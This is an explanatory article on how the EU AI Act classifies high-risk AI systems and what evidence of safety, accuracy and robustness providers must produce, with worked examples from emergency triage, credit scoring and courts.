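# Demonstrating that high-risk AI systems are safe, predictable and robust under EU law: evidence in medicine, lending and the courts

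## Which AI systems does EU law call high-risk, and when do the duties start?

The AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, is the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence. The European Commission proposed it in 2021, the European Parliament and the Council agreed on a final text, and it entered into force on 1 August 2024. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), usually called the Digital Omnibus on AI, amended the Act in July 2026 and, among other changes, moved the start of the rules for high-risk systems.

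The Act sets stricter requirements for riskier AI systems. The European Commission's *AI Act*, an overview for the general public, distinguishes four levels of risk. The law bans nine practices, including social scoring. High-risk systems are legal only if they meet a long list of requirements. A third group must meet transparency requirements. For instance, a chatbot must make clear to users that they are not talking to a human. All other systems can be sold with almost no requirements. An estimate from the time of the proposal, which the Commission repeats in its answers to common questions, put these at 85% of AI systems.

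EU law's demands for evidence about AI apply almost entirely to high-risk systems. A developer has to show, before selling such a system and throughout its use, that the remaining risks are acceptable and that the system is accurate and robust enough for its job.

To be high-risk, software must first be an AI system under Article 3(1), which means that it operates with some autonomy and infers from its input how to produce outputs such as predictions, recommendations or decisions. A model that has learned from past loans which applicants tend to default is an AI system in this sense. The definition excludes software that only carries out rules written by people, such as a bank's automated rule that rejects every applicant below a certain income.

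### Who owes the duties, and for what use

Most of the duties fall on the provider, which is whoever develops an AI system, or has it developed, and puts it on the market or into service under their own name. A deployer is an organisation that uses the system under its own authority. If a company sells scan-reading software to a hospital, the company is the provider and the hospital is the deployer. A bank that builds its own credit model and uses it is both.

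A deployer can also become a provider without meaning to. Under Article 25(1), anyone who puts their own name on a high-risk system, substantially modifies one, or changes the purpose of an ordinary system so that it becomes high-risk is treated as its provider. The original provider then has to help the new one with information, technical access and other assistance. That duty dates from 2024, and the 2026 amendment specified that the help includes, where relevant, technical documentation, information about known limitations and failure modes, and access for testing. The duty does not apply if the original provider had clearly specified that its system was not to be turned into a high-risk one. A bank that uses a general-purpose chatbot to assess loan applicants may therefore have to produce evidence about a model it did not build, with no right to its maker's help.

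Whether a system is high-risk and the standard for testing it both depend on its intended purpose. This is the use the provider describes, including its context and conditions, whether in the instructions, the sales material or the technical documentation. Reasonably foreseeable misuse is by definition outside the intended purpose.

This gives the provider much power over its own classification and tempts it to describe the product narrowly. The European Commission tries to limit that in its *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026). If a provider presents a system as good for nearly anything and does not consistently rule out high-risk uses, the Commission will treat those uses as part of the intended purpose. Excluding them in the terms of service is not enough when the advertising or the worked examples promote them. Splitting a task among several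 programs does not help either, because the draft extends the same principle to linked systems and AI agents whose combined actions serve a high-risk purpose, as the law firm Arthur Cox notes.

### Two routes to high-risk status

The first route, in Article 6(1), is based on product safety law. Annex I of the Act lists EU laws on particular kinds of product. An AI system is high-risk if it is a product covered by one of these laws, or a safety component of one, and the product must undergo third-party conformity assessment. In this assessment, an outside body checks that the product meets the legal requirements. In medicine, for example, software that looks for tumours in scans can itself be a medical device, and the Commission gives AI in robot-assisted surgery as an example of a safety component. The medical device rules determine which medical software needs the outside check.

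The definition of a safety component changed in 2026 because the European Parliament and Council thought the old one was too vague and likely to cover too much. A component now qualifies if its purpose is to prevent or reduce risks to the health and safety of people or property, or if its failure would endanger them. AI that serves only convenience, efficiency or the non-safety aspects of quality control does not qualify. Under Article 6(1b), a component whose failure would endanger health and safety qualifies however the provider describes it. This largely prevents providers from avoiding the definition by describing a component's purpose narrowly, which the preamble seems to allow again by stressing that the provider determines the purpose. The amendment also excluded products that need an outside check only for reasons unrelated to health and safety, such as radio interference that does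 not affect health.

Annex I has two sections, and which one covers a product affects what the developer has to show. Section A includes medical devices, and the Act's requirements apply to them directly, alongside the device rules. Section B covers aviation, cars and, since 2026, machinery, where the requirements apply mainly through the sector's own legislation. By 2 August 2027, the Commission has to specify where product law in Section A already protects people equally well, so that particular AI Act duties can be limited there.

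The second route, in Article 6(2), covers the uses listed in Annex III, whether or not the AI is part of a product or needs an outside check. The list spans eight areas: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential private and public services, law enforcement, migration and border control, and justice and democratic processes. Lending falls under essential services, where the list includes AI that evaluates people's creditworthiness or sets their credit score. The courts fall under justice, where the list includes AI that helps a judge research and interpret facts and law or apply the law to a case. Each entry has its own limits and exceptions. Some systems qualify by both routes, and their providers follow the assessment procedure in the product law.

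### The way out, and the Commission's draft guidelines

Article 6(3) exempts some Annex III systems, but none that are high-risk by the product route. To be exempt, a system must pose no significant risk of harm, which includes not materially influencing the outcome of a decision, and it must fit at least one of four descriptions. It may perform a narrow procedural task, such as sorting incoming documents into categories. It may improve work a person has already finished, for example by polishing the language of a draft. It may look for departures from earlier patterns of decision, provided it does not replace or influence the human assessment without proper human review. Or it may do preparatory work, such as translating files that someone will later assess.

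As the Slovenian regulator AKOS explains, an Annex III system that profiles individuals is always high-risk. Profiling means the automated processing of personal data to evaluate a person, including their economic situation, so practically no credit-scoring model can qualify for the exemption from high-risk status. A court's translation tool is more likely to qualify.

The provider decides whether the exemption applies. It has to document a self-assessment before release, as the law firm Hogan Lovells notes, and register the system in an EU database. The 2026 amendment shortened the database entry but kept the duty to register. Authorities can ask to see the assessment, but nobody checks it beforehand. A provider that wrongly exempts itself will therefore produce none of the safety evidence that the Act requires, and nobody will ask for that evidence until an authority notices the mistake.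 Osborne Clarke, in *European Commission publishes draft AI Act guidelines on high-risk classification* (2026), warns that the exemption could be narrower than many providers expect.

The European Commission was due to publish guidelines on such classification questions by 2 February 2026, but it published only a draft, on 19 May, with worked examples of systems that are and are not high-risk. It took comments until 23 July. According to the compliance vendor Secure Privacy, the Commission has said that it will adopt the final version by the end of 2026; none appears to have come out by early December. The final guidelines will not be binding, because only the Court of Justice of the European Union can interpret the Act authoritatively, but national authorities will probably start from them. The draft mentions the postponed start dates, but its account of systems already on the market still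 uses the old cut-off of 2 August 2026.

### When the duties start

The high-risk rules apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in Annex III, including lending and the courts, and from 2 August 2028 to products under Annex I, including medical devices. The original dates were 2 August 2026 and 2 August 2027 respectively. Most of the Act's bans have applied since February 2025, its rules on outside assessment bodies since August 2025, and most of the rest since August 2026. But as of December 2026, no developer has to meet the high-risk requirements yet.

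Parliament and Council explain in the preamble to the amendment that they delayed the duties because the technical standards meant to set out how developers could comply were late, and member states were slow to set up the authorities and assessment arrangements. They judged that starting on time would have raised costs more than was justified. By October 2026, one harmonised standard for high-risk AI had appeared and the rest were still in development, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline that its research service keeps up to date. The new start dates are fixed, so the duties will apply even if the standards are late again, unless the legislators intervene a second time.

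The European Parliament adopted the amendment on 16 June 2026, according to its official record of the vote, *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence* (2026). The Council adopted it on 29 June, according to a footnote in the regulation. The same timeline wrongly gives 29 May as the date for both, perhaps a slip for 29 June. The presidents of the two institutions signed the amendment on 8 July. It appeared in the Official Journal on 24 July and entered into force three days later.

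Under Article 111(2), if a provider lawfully placed a high-risk system on the market before the relevant start date, the Act's high-risk rules apply to it only once its design changes significantly. The European Parliament and Council specify that selling a single unit before that date is enough, and that the provider may then keep selling units of the same type and model without additional certification. A credit-scoring product first sold in November 2027 could therefore stay on sale for years without the evidence required of a rival launched a month later, though it would still have to comply with banking and data protection law.

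Summaries of the law tend to blur the rule for public authorities. The second sentence of Article 111(2) gives providers and deployers of high-risk systems intended for public authorities until 2 August 2030 to comply "in any case". The context strongly suggests that this deadline covers only systems already on the market, although the sentence itself has no such limit and could be mistaken for a general extension for the public sector. The heading of Article 111 refers to systems already on the market, and the start dates in Article 113 have no exception for public bodies. The words "in any case" also make sense only as a limit on the previous sentence, which would otherwise let an unchanged old system remain exempt indefinitely. The preamble to the original Act supports this reading, since it presents the 2030 date as an exceptional duty in the interest of public accountability.

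So the 2030 date is best read as covering only systems already on the market. A court that has used the same research tool since 2026 would have until August 2030, but a tool that first reaches the courts in 2028 would have to comply at once. The Court of Justice has not ruled on this. The Act also does not define a public authority, so it is unclear whether the later date applies to, for example, a publicly owned hospital.

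### Some vocabulary for reading test results

Much of the evidence for a high-risk system comes from counting its errors on a test set, a collection of cases with known answers that the developer did not use to build the system. In an invented example, a provider tests a scan-reading system on 1,000 patients, 100 of whom have the disease.

| | Ill | Healthy | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| System raises an alarm | 90 | 90 | 180 |
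| System raises no alarm | 10 | 810 | 820 |
| Total | 100 | 900 | 1,000 |

Sensitivity is the share of ill patients that the system flags, here 90 of 100, or 90%. Specificity is the share of healthy patients that it does not flag, here 810 of 900, or 90%. Overall accuracy, the share of all patients it classifies correctly, is also 90%, but it is a poor guide because a system that flagged no one would score the same 90% while missing every ill patient. The same arithmetic applies in lending, with borrowers who default in place of ill patients.

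Most such systems produce a score, and someone chooses the threshold above which it counts as an alarm. A lower threshold catches more ill patients but also raises more false alarms among healthy ones, so sensitivity rises as specificity falls. The AUC ("area under the curve") summarises performance over all thresholds. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen ill patient scores higher than a randomly chosen healthy one, with ties counting as half. If three ill patients score 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4 and two healthy ones score 0.6 and 0.2, the ill patient scores higher in five of the six possible pairs, so the AUC is 5/6, or about 0.83. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. The AUC depends only on the order of the scores, so halving every score leaves it unchanged, even if doctors had been reading a score of 0.8 as an 80% chance of disease.

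All these figures describe the patients in the test set. Distribution shift is a difference between the data on which a developer built or tested a system and the data it processes in use. If the same system is used in a screening programme where only 20 people in 1,000 are ill, and its sensitivity and specificity stay at 90%, it will detect 18 of the 20 and raise false alarms for 98 of the 980 healthy people. Only 18 of its 116 alarms, fewer than one in six, will be correct, compared with half in the original test, even though the software has not changed. A new type of scanner could have a worse effect, because it may alter the images themselves and lower sensitivity and specificity as well.

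## What must the developer of a high-risk system demonstrate?

Articles 8 to 15 of the AI Act contain the requirements for high-risk systems. Article 16 makes the provider responsible for meeting them, and for demonstrating that the system complies when a national authority makes a reasoned request. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) is a marked-up copy of the law with the current wording.

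No article explicitly requires a system to be safe, predictable and robust. Safety is covered mainly by Article 9, on risk management, and robustness by Article 15. Predictability has no article of its own, but parts of Articles 13 and 15 amount to a duty to make a system's performance foreseeable.

Article 8 adds that compliance depends on the system's intended purpose and on the generally acknowledged state of the art. *AI Risk Management* (2026), a draft standard from the European standards organisations CEN and CENELEC, defines that state of the art as what people in the field currently accept as good practice, which need not include the latest research. The phrase is therefore probably less demanding than it sounds.

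### Safety as acceptable risk

The Act defines risk as the combination of a harm's probability and severity. Under Article 9, the provider must identify the known and reasonably foreseeable risks to health, safety or fundamental rights, estimate them, and take measures against them. The provider must continue this process for as long as the system exists, adding any risks that emerge from data on its use after release.

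The provider must first eliminate or reduce risks through the system's design, as far as technically feasible. It must then add controls, where appropriate, for the risks it cannot eliminate. It must also inform deployers and, if necessary, train them. A provider therefore cannot simply warn about a defect in the manual if it could have repaired it.

Article 9(5) requires the residual risk, which is the risk that remains after these measures, to be acceptable both for each hazard and for the system as a whole, since several tolerable risks can add up to too much. The article does not specify who decides what is acceptable or what the comparison should be, which could be current practice, the system's own benefits or a fixed limit. EU medical device law requires risks to be weighed against benefits to the patient, whereas Article 9 does not mention benefits. The draft from CEN and CENELEC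 specifies no acceptable levels and leaves the decision to the provider, who must set objective criteria for acceptable risk.

Article 9(3) limits the whole article to risks that the provider can reasonably reduce through design, development or adequate technical information. This excludes few risks, because a provider can at least warn deployers about most of them. The provider probably also has to reduce the risks of foreseeable misuse, although the wording is less clear on this point. Article 9(2) requires an estimate of those risks, but the measures it then prescribes refer back only to the risks of intended use. Read literally, it would let a provider estimate the risks of misuse and do nothing about them. Article 9(5), however, requires the reduction of all the risks evaluated under Article 9(2).

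In lending and the courts, the main risks are to fundamental rights. For example, a credit model may reject applicants from one ethnic group more often without good reason. It is harder to assign a probability and severity to such a harm than to a missed diagnosis. The draft standard has a separate annex on how to set criteria for acceptable interference with rights.

### Testing against limits set in advance

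Article 9 also contains the Act's main rules on testing. Tests must help the provider choose its risk measures, and must ensure that the system performs consistently for its intended purpose and meets the other requirements. The provider may test at any stage of development but must test before release. Under Article 9(8), it must test against metrics and "probabilistic thresholds" that it defined beforehand and that suit the intended purpose.

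A metric is what the provider measures, such as sensitivity, and a threshold is the result that counts as a pass, not the score above which a system raises an alarm. Setting both before the test matters because a provider that has seen the results can nearly always find some metric on which its system does well. The Act does not require the provider to deposit its thresholds before the test, so the proof that they came first is in the provider's own dated records. Under the draft standard, a written test plan belongs in the risk management file, which holds the documents produced throughout the risk management process.

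The Act does not define "probabilistic threshold" either. The term most naturally means a limit on how often something may go wrong, such as missing at most 5% of seriously ill patients. It is unclear whether the provider must also test enough cases to show that a good result was not luck.

Testing on real people before release is optional and subject to the conditions in Article 60. The provider needs a plan and the approval of the market surveillance authority, the national body that polices products on sale. Where national law allows tacit approval, the provider may treat the plan as approved if the authority does not answer within 30 days. The test may last up to six months and can be extended once, for up to six more. Participants generally have to give informed consent, and the system's recommendations must be ones that can be disregarded or reversed. In an emergency department, these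 conditions would favour running new software in the background while staff make their decisions without it.

### Robustness against accidents and attacks

Two paragraphs of Article 15 cover robustness in the everyday sense, the ability to keep working when conditions are bad. Paragraph 4 requires the system to be "as resilient as possible" to errors, faults and inconsistencies in itself or its environment, particularly those that arise from its interaction with people and other systems. The provider may achieve this with backups or fail-safe plans. Paragraph 5, which the Act treats as a matter of cybersecurity, requires the system to resist outsiders who try to alter its use, outputs or performance, for instance by corrupting the training data or crafting inputs that cause mistakes.

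*Lost in Vagueness* (Tamponi, Prunkl and colleagues, 2025) explains that the technical literature, unlike the Act, commonly uses "robustness" for both, and distinguishes adversarial robustness from natural robustness. Natural robustness includes distribution shift, as when a hospital with older patients starts using the software. Such a change is not obviously an "error, fault or inconsistency" under Article 15(4). A provider would be unwise to rely on that doubt, because Article 15(1) separately requires consistent performance throughout the lifecycle and Article 10 requires data that reflect the setting of use.

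Under Article 15(4), the provider of a system that keeps learning after release must also eliminate or reduce as far as possible the risk of feedback loops, in which the system's outputs influence the data it learns from next. For example, if a triage system flags a patient, doctors may admit that patient to intensive care as a precaution, and the admission then looks like proof that the flag was right.

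### Predictability from three separate duties

Article 15(1) requires high-risk systems to achieve an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and to perform consistently in these respects throughout their lifecycle. Article 15(3) requires the provider to declare the level of accuracy and the metrics in the instructions for use. Article 13 also requires the instructions to state the level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity that the provider has tested and the deployer can expect, along with any known or foreseeable circumstances that may affect it. The instructions must also describe circumstances that could endanger health, safety or fundamental rights, including foreseeable misuse.

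Together, these duties require a provider to predict how its system will perform in hospitals or banks it may never have seen, as well as report past results. The provider must state the level of accuracy it expects and name the conditions under which that prediction is likely to fail. If it already plans to change the system after release, the instructions must describe the changes and their effect on performance.

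The forecast covers error rates. Neither Article 13 nor Article 15 requires the provider to predict which patients or borrowers the system will assess wrongly. Article 13 requires the provider to describe the system's performance for particular groups only "when appropriate", and its ability to explain its outputs only "where applicable".

### Data, logs and documents

Test results depend on the quality of the data, so Article 10 requires training, validation and testing data to be relevant, sufficiently representative, and as free of errors and as complete as possible for the intended purpose. The data must also take account of the place, context and behaviour particular to the setting where the system will be used. The provider must examine the data for bias and correct any it finds. Since 2026, Article 4a, rather than Article 10(5), has governed the exceptional use of sensitive data, such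 as ethnicity, for this purpose. If the provider did not train the system on data, these requirements apply only to the test data.

Article 10(2) also requires the provider to state its assumptions about what the data measure, which can reveal mistakes. For example, a developer might use admission to intensive care as a sign that a patient was critically ill, but in a hospital short of beds, some critically ill patients are never admitted. A system trained on those records would learn partly who is ill and partly who gets a bed, and testing it on similar records would not expose the mistake.

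Under Article 12, the system must be able to record events automatically throughout its life, so that people can later identify dangerous situations and monitor its performance. The Act specifies which events to record only for certain biometric systems. The provider must keep any logs under its control for at least six months.

Article 11 requires technical documentation that demonstrates compliance, which the provider must write before release and update afterwards. Annex IV lists its minimum contents, including the testing procedures, the main characteristics of the test data, the metrics, the test logs and "all test reports dated and signed by the responsible persons". The word "all" suggests that a provider must also file the tests its system failed. Annex IV also requires an explanation of why the chosen metrics are appropriate, and a record of trade-offs between requirements. Annex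 IV does not mention thresholds, though a description of the tests or of the risk management system would hardly be complete without them.

Small and medium-sized companies may use a simplified form, and the 2026 amendment extended this option to somewhat larger firms. If product safety law already requires a technical file, the provider produces one combined set of documents.

The table matches each duty with documents that would show the duty has been met. Annex IV requires some of these, and others are common engineering practice. For robustness, *Assessing High-Risk AI Systems under the EU AI Act* (2025) proposes stress-testing the system with extreme loads and unusual cases, checking that the provider can detect changes in the data, and deliberately introducing faults under realistic conditions.

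| Duty | What the provider must show | What would document it |
|---|---|---|
| Risk management, Art. 9(2) and (5) | It has identified and reduced foreseeable risks, and the rest are acceptable | Risk management file with criteria for acceptable risk |
| Testing, Art. 9(6) and (8) | The system meets thresholds set before the test | Dated test plan, test logs, signed reports |
| Data, Art. 10 | The data suit the purpose, setting and people concerned | Description of data sources, labelling and gaps; bias analysis |
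| Logs, Art. 12 | The system records relevant events automatically | Logging plan and sample logs |
| Information, Art. 13 | Deployers can interpret outputs and know the limits | Instructions for use |
| Human oversight, Art. 14 | People can understand, override and stop the system | Assessment of oversight measures |
| Consistency, Art. 15(1) | Performance stays appropriate over the lifecycle | Tests on newer data, monitoring plan |
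| Accuracy, Art. 15(3) | The declared level and metric match the tests | Instructions for use, checked against test reports |
| Errors and faults, Art. 15(4) | The system withstands them or fails safely | Stress-test and fault reports, backup plan |
| Attacks, Art. 15(5) | The system resists manipulation | Threat analysis and results of simulated attacks |

Deployers receive the instructions but have no general right to the test reports, which are for authorities and outside assessors. Providers of most Annex III systems must also upload their instructions to the EU database. Outsiders will therefore often be able to read the declared accuracy but not check how the provider arrived at it.

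### A triage tool from risk to report

Suppose a company develops software for emergency departments. It reads a new patient's age, symptoms and vital signs, and flags anyone who may need intensive care within a day, so that a doctor sees them at once. Annex III lists emergency patient triage, so the tool is high-risk even if it is not a medical device.

The company starts by identifying the risks. The worst foreseeable harm is that the tool fails to flag a critically ill patient, who then deteriorates in the waiting room. The developers expect this most often among people over 75, who can have a serious infection without a fever. A busy nurse might also leave out the blood oxygen reading, or the tool might flag so many people that the flags no longer help.

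Sensitivity is the obvious metric for missed patients. Overall accuracy would be nearly useless, because only about 5% of arrivals are critically ill. The company finds that nurses working without the tool miss 8% of critically ill patients, and decides that the tool must do clearly better. Before any test, it writes down three thresholds: the tool must flag at least 95% of critically ill patients overall, at least 93% of those over 75, and no more than 25% of all arrivals.

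It then runs the tool on records of 8,000 past visits to two hospitals that supplied no training data. Of 400 critically ill patients, the tool flags 381, just over 95%. But it flags only 135 of the 150 who are over 75, or 90%, so it fails. Lowering the threshold to 90% after seeing this result would defeat the purpose of Article 9(8). The company instead retrains the model with more records of older patients. It tests the new version on 8,000 visits to a third hospital, because the developers have now learned from the first set.

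| | Threshold | First test | Second test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Critically ill patients flagged | at least 95% | 381 of 400 (95%) | 388 of 400 (97%) |
| Critically ill patients over 75 flagged | at least 93% | 135 of 150 (90%) | 152 of 160 (95%) |
| All arrivals flagged | at most 25% | 1,440 of 8,000 (18%) | 1,760 of 8,000 (22%) |

The new version passes, but it raises more flags. To test robustness, the company deletes the blood oxygen reading from every record and runs the tool again. It now flags only 352 of the 400, or 88%. The company then changes the design so that, when this reading is missing, the tool gives no score and refers the patient to a nurse. This is the kind of fail-safe that Article 15(4) suggests.

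The tool still misses 12 critically ill patients in 400. The company judges this acceptable because 3% is well below the nurses' 8%, and because a nurse can still send any patient straight to a doctor. But the 12 may include patients whom a nurse would have recognised, and a nurse who trusts the tool may stop looking for them. A careful company would address this in its risk file, perhaps by testing nurses and the tool together.

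The company puts both test reports, including the failure, in the technical documentation, signed and dated, along with its reason for choosing sensitivity. The instructions for use give the 97% and 95% figures, describe the hospital the figures come from, and warn that the company did not test the tool on children. Article 9(9) requires the company to consider whether the tool is likely to adversely affect people under 18, so it also blocks scores for them. The logs record each score, its inputs, the software version, and whether a nurse overrode the score.

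### The dispute over vague terms

An authority might think the triage company should have demanded 98%. It could challenge the reasoning in the file, but it could not cite a required figure, because the Act sets no numerical threshold for accuracy, robustness or residual risk. The Act uses words such as "appropriate", "acceptable" and "sufficiently".

*Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (Nolte, Rateike and Finck, 2025) criticises Article 15 on legal and technical grounds. Article 15 uses two different standards for robustness. Its first paragraph requires an "appropriate" level, which implies that a provider can stop improving the system once it is good enough. Its fourth paragraph requires the system to be "as resilient as possible". Taken literally, this means the provider can never stop, because it could nearly always add another backup. The Act also does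 not define "consistent" performance or the "lifecycle" over which it must last, so a provider cannot tell from the text whether a fall in sensitivity from 97% to 95% over three years would be a breach.

The two standards can probably be reconciled. Article 8 ties every requirement to the system's intended purpose and the state of the art, and Article 9(4) refers to an appropriate balance between measures. On that reading, "as resilient as possible" means as resilient as good practice allows for this kind of use. *Risk Reasonableness and Residual Harm under the EU AI Act* connects the Act's concept of risk with the EU principles of precaution and proportionality, and with the safety engineering rule ALARP, "as low as reasonably practicable". ALARP requires reducing a risk until the effort of reducing it further would far outweigh the benefit. This would give courts a workable way to interpret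 the Act, but the provider, which has an obvious interest in the answer, would still have to decide what is reasonable in its own case.

Tamponi and colleagues object that Article 15 gives no parameters, metrics or acceptability thresholds, and warn of arbitrary choices and superficial compliance. In their view, a claim of robustness means little until the provider says which aspect of performance must stay stable and which disturbances the system must withstand. A company could test its triage tool against small typing errors, find no effect, and truthfully call it robust, even if it never tested the tool with a missing oxygen reading.

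The usual reason given for not setting a single accuracy threshold is that no one number could fit every use. According to the JRC's *Harmonised Standards for the European AI Act*, a brief from the European Commission's research service, even technical standards may be unable to prescribe accuracy metrics and thresholds for every high-risk system. The brief recommends that standards instead require providers to show that the metrics and thresholds they choose are appropriate and effective.

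Tamponi and colleagues' examples support this reply. A filter that selects videos for children should let nothing harmful through, even if it blocks many harmless videos. A system that looks for shoplifters may raise some false alarms if it catches most thieves. Even two similar medical systems can need different tests. The paper compares a study of software that detects kidney cancer in tissue images with a study of software that looks for signs of tuberculosis in chest X-rays. Both used the same broad type of neural network and compared the AUC before and after a disturbance. But the first study attacked its system with manipulated images, while the second tested a system trained on Chinese patients on American ones. A limit on the fall in AUC would therefore have meant something different in each study.

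This is a good argument against putting a number in the Act itself, but a much weaker one against setting numbers for particular uses, such as a minimum sensitivity for emergency triage in adults. Tamponi and colleagues propose adding standards for individual domains to the general ones, along with a shared collection of recommended tests that experts keep up to date. They note that the Commission has already asked for standards that give providers at least a range of technical options to choose from, and they doubt that general standards alone can do this. Domain standards may take too long to write, since the standards bodies have been late even with the general ones. A fixed minimum could also become outdated as systems improve, and providers might aim no higher.

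Generative AI makes the problem harder. *Governance-as-Code* (2026) notes that accuracy is well defined for systems that sort cases into categories, which can be assessed with measures such as the AUC. No measure is equally settled for a system that summarises court files, since a summary can be correct in every sentence and still omit the decisive fact. The paper also questions whether providers can foresee all the risks of large models, because some abilities appear only at a certain size and developers cannot predict them from smaller versions. A provider that builds on another company's model also has the problem of obtaining that model's test results. *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* (2026) turns Article 15 into a list of questions for providers of hiring software, including what contractual safeguards guarantee that accuracy remains appropriate when the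 system includes such a model.

For now, providers have little official help with any of this. The Commission's draft guidelines of May 2026 cover only which systems are high-risk, and guidance on the duties themselves is still to come (Bollard, King and colleagues, *High Risk AI System Guidance Published*, 2026). According to the European Parliament's timeline, only one harmonised standard had appeared by October 2026, and it covers quality management in the provider's organisation. Much of the meaning of "appropriate" will therefore depend on standards that committees are still writing. On 27 November 2026, Ombudswoman Teresa Anjinho called on the Commission to make that work more transparent (European Ombudsman, *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026).

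## Who checks the evidence, and what does passing the check prove?

A high-risk system cannot go on the market until someone has compared the provider's evidence with the requirements, a procedure called conformity assessment. For credit-scoring and judicial systems, the provider does this itself. For medical devices, a notified body does it. This is an independent organisation that a member state has designated for the task.

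### Two routes to the market

The provider of a credit-scoring or judicial system follows the internal control procedure in Annex VI. It first verifies that its quality management system meets Article 17, which requires written procedures for matters such as design, testing, data management and incident reporting. It then examines its own technical documentation to judge whether the AI system meets the requirements. Finally, it verifies that its development process and its plan for monitoring the system after release match that documentation.

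Annex VI requires no new tests, and its procedure ends without a certificate. The annex does not expressly require the checker to be independent of the developers, so the team that built a bank's credit model could also approve it. The provider may hire an outside auditor, but the auditor's approval has no special status under the Act.

The rules are stricter for biometric systems such as face recognition. Their providers may assess themselves only if they have fully applied official technical standards, and otherwise need a notified body. Article 43(2) sets no such condition for systems used in lending or the courts, whose providers may assess themselves even if no standard exists.

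When device law requires an outside check of a medical device, Article 43(3) of the AI Act makes the Act's requirements part of the same assessment. The manufacturer chooses and pays a notified body, and submits its quality management system and technical documentation. The body audits the company and reviews the documents. If it is satisfied, it issues a certificate for up to five years and then audits the company at least once a year. For many medium-risk devices, it reviews the documents for only a representative sample of the manufacturer's products, so a certificate does not always mean that an assessor has read the test report for that particular product. In December 2025, the Commission proposed a reform of device law that would simplify parts of this procedure.

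The AI Act also lets notified bodies obtain full access to the training and test data where relevant. A notified body can require more tests, and must run adequate ones itself if it is not satisfied with the provider's. As a last resort, it can demand access to the trained model. Nobody has comparable powers over a credit model before its release.

Some product laws, though not the one on medical devices, let a manufacturer avoid the outside check by applying harmonised standards. The European Parliament and Council confirm in the preamble to the 2026 amendment that manufacturers can still do this when the product contains high-risk AI.

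On both routes, the provider then signs an EU declaration of conformity, which it must keep for ten years. By signing, it takes responsibility for the system's compliance. It also adds the CE marking, the same one found on toys and chargers. The marking is the provider's own statement that the product meets EU law, though many buyers take it for official approval.

| | Credit-scoring and judicial systems | Medical devices that need an outside check |
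|---|---|---|
| Who runs the tests | Provider | Provider, and the notified body if it is not satisfied |
| Who judges the evidence | Provider | Notified body, in some cases from a sample of products |
| Certificate | None | From the notified body, for a limited period |
| Declaration of conformity | Signed by the provider | Signed by the provider |
| CE marking | Yes | Yes, with the notified body's number |
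| Registration | EU database for high-risk AI | EU database for medical devices |

The provider must repeat the assessment after a substantial modification, which is an unforeseen change that affects compliance or alters the intended purpose. If a system keeps learning after release, changes that the provider planned and documented at the first assessment do not count as substantial modifications.

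### Inspections after release

Market surveillance authorities can investigate any high-risk system on sale. For banks, the authority is normally the financial supervisor. For judicial AI systems, it is normally the data protection authority, which must not interfere with judges' independence. An authority can demand the documentation and the data sets, and in some circumstances the source code. If a system breaks the rules, the authority can order the provider to correct it, withdraw it from sale or recall it. Fines for breaching a provider's main duties can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, with a lower cap for small and medium-sized companies.

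For most credit-scoring and judicial systems, these inspectors will be the first outsiders with a right to see the full evidence. The Act does not require them to examine every system, so many providers may never have to show their test reports to anyone.

Under Article 82, if an authority finds that a system complies with the Act but still presents a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights, it must require the provider to remove that risk. The legislators evidently did not regard compliance as proof of safety.

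### What a harmonised standard adds

Assessors need more concrete criteria than the word "appropriate". Since 1985, EU product laws have mostly set out general requirements and left the details to harmonised standards, which private standards organisations write at the Commission's request. For the AI Act, CEN and CENELEC write the standards through a joint committee, JTC 21. The Commission reviews each finished standard and, if it approves, cites it in the Official Journal. A system that meets a cited standard has a presumption of conformity, which means that authorities and notified bodies must start by assuming it meets the legal requirements the standard covers.

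An authority can still rebut the presumption with evidence that the system does not meet the requirements. A member state or the European Parliament can also object to the standard itself. The European Commission may then restrict or withdraw the standard's citation, as it explains in a reply to the European Ombudsman. Standards are voluntary, but a provider that does not use them has to find its own way to demonstrate compliance.

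The first standard under the Act is EN 18286:2026, on quality management. The Commission cited it through Implementing Decision (EU) 2026/2274, which took effect on 14 October 2026, according to the policy tracker Digital Policy Alert (2026). The *Artificial Intelligence standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2026), which the European Trade Union Confederation (ETUC) helps to produce, reports that the draft failed its first public enquiry in January because too few national members voted for it and those that did represented too small a share of the population. The enquiry also produced 1,288 comments, and the committee scheduled a five-day meeting in London in March to settle the disputed ones. The final vote closed on 11 June, according to iTeh Standards' catalogue entry *Artificial intelligence* (2026). The failed vote was on an earlier text, so it gives little reason to distrust the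 final one.

EN 18286 changes rather little about the evidence for a particular system, although *EN 18286 in the Spotlight*, an announcement by the standards bodies CEN and CENELEC, says "This standard changes everything". The standard covers the provider's duties under Article 17, so it can support a presumption that a company has proper procedures for testing its products, but not that any product passed a demanding test. The company in the triage example could follow EN 18286 in every detail and still sell a tool that misses one critically ill patient in ten.

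Buyers may also see certificates for ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard on managing AI, but these give no presumption of conformity with the Act. The Commission examined the standard and found it unsuitable for Article 17 because its concept of risk and its overall aim differ from the Act's. CEN and CENELEC have since considered adopting it as a European standard, but they do not intend it to become a harmonised standard under the Act.

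### The unfinished standards

The standards that would cover the systems themselves in more detail are still drafts. Portail Qualité's *AI Act and Standardization* (2026), a data sheet from Luxembourg's standards authorities, listed most of them as under development in July 2026. The table combines that list with the February ETUC newsletter and German project records.

| Subject | Draft | Latest known state |
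|---|---|---|
| Risk management | prEN 18228 | Text sent to the Commission after December 2025; in development in July 2026 |
| Logging | prEN 18229-1 | In development in July 2026, as was a related international standard, ISO/IEC 24970 |
| Cybersecurity | prEN 18282 | In development in July 2026 |
| Bias | prEN 18283 | Due to reach the Commission by 15 June 2026; in development in July |
| Data quality | prEN 18284 | Due to reach the Commission by 15 June 2026; in development in July |
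| Accuracy | prEN 18229-4 | German project opened on 4 August 2026 |
| Robustness | prEN 18229-5 | German project opened on 4 August 2026 |

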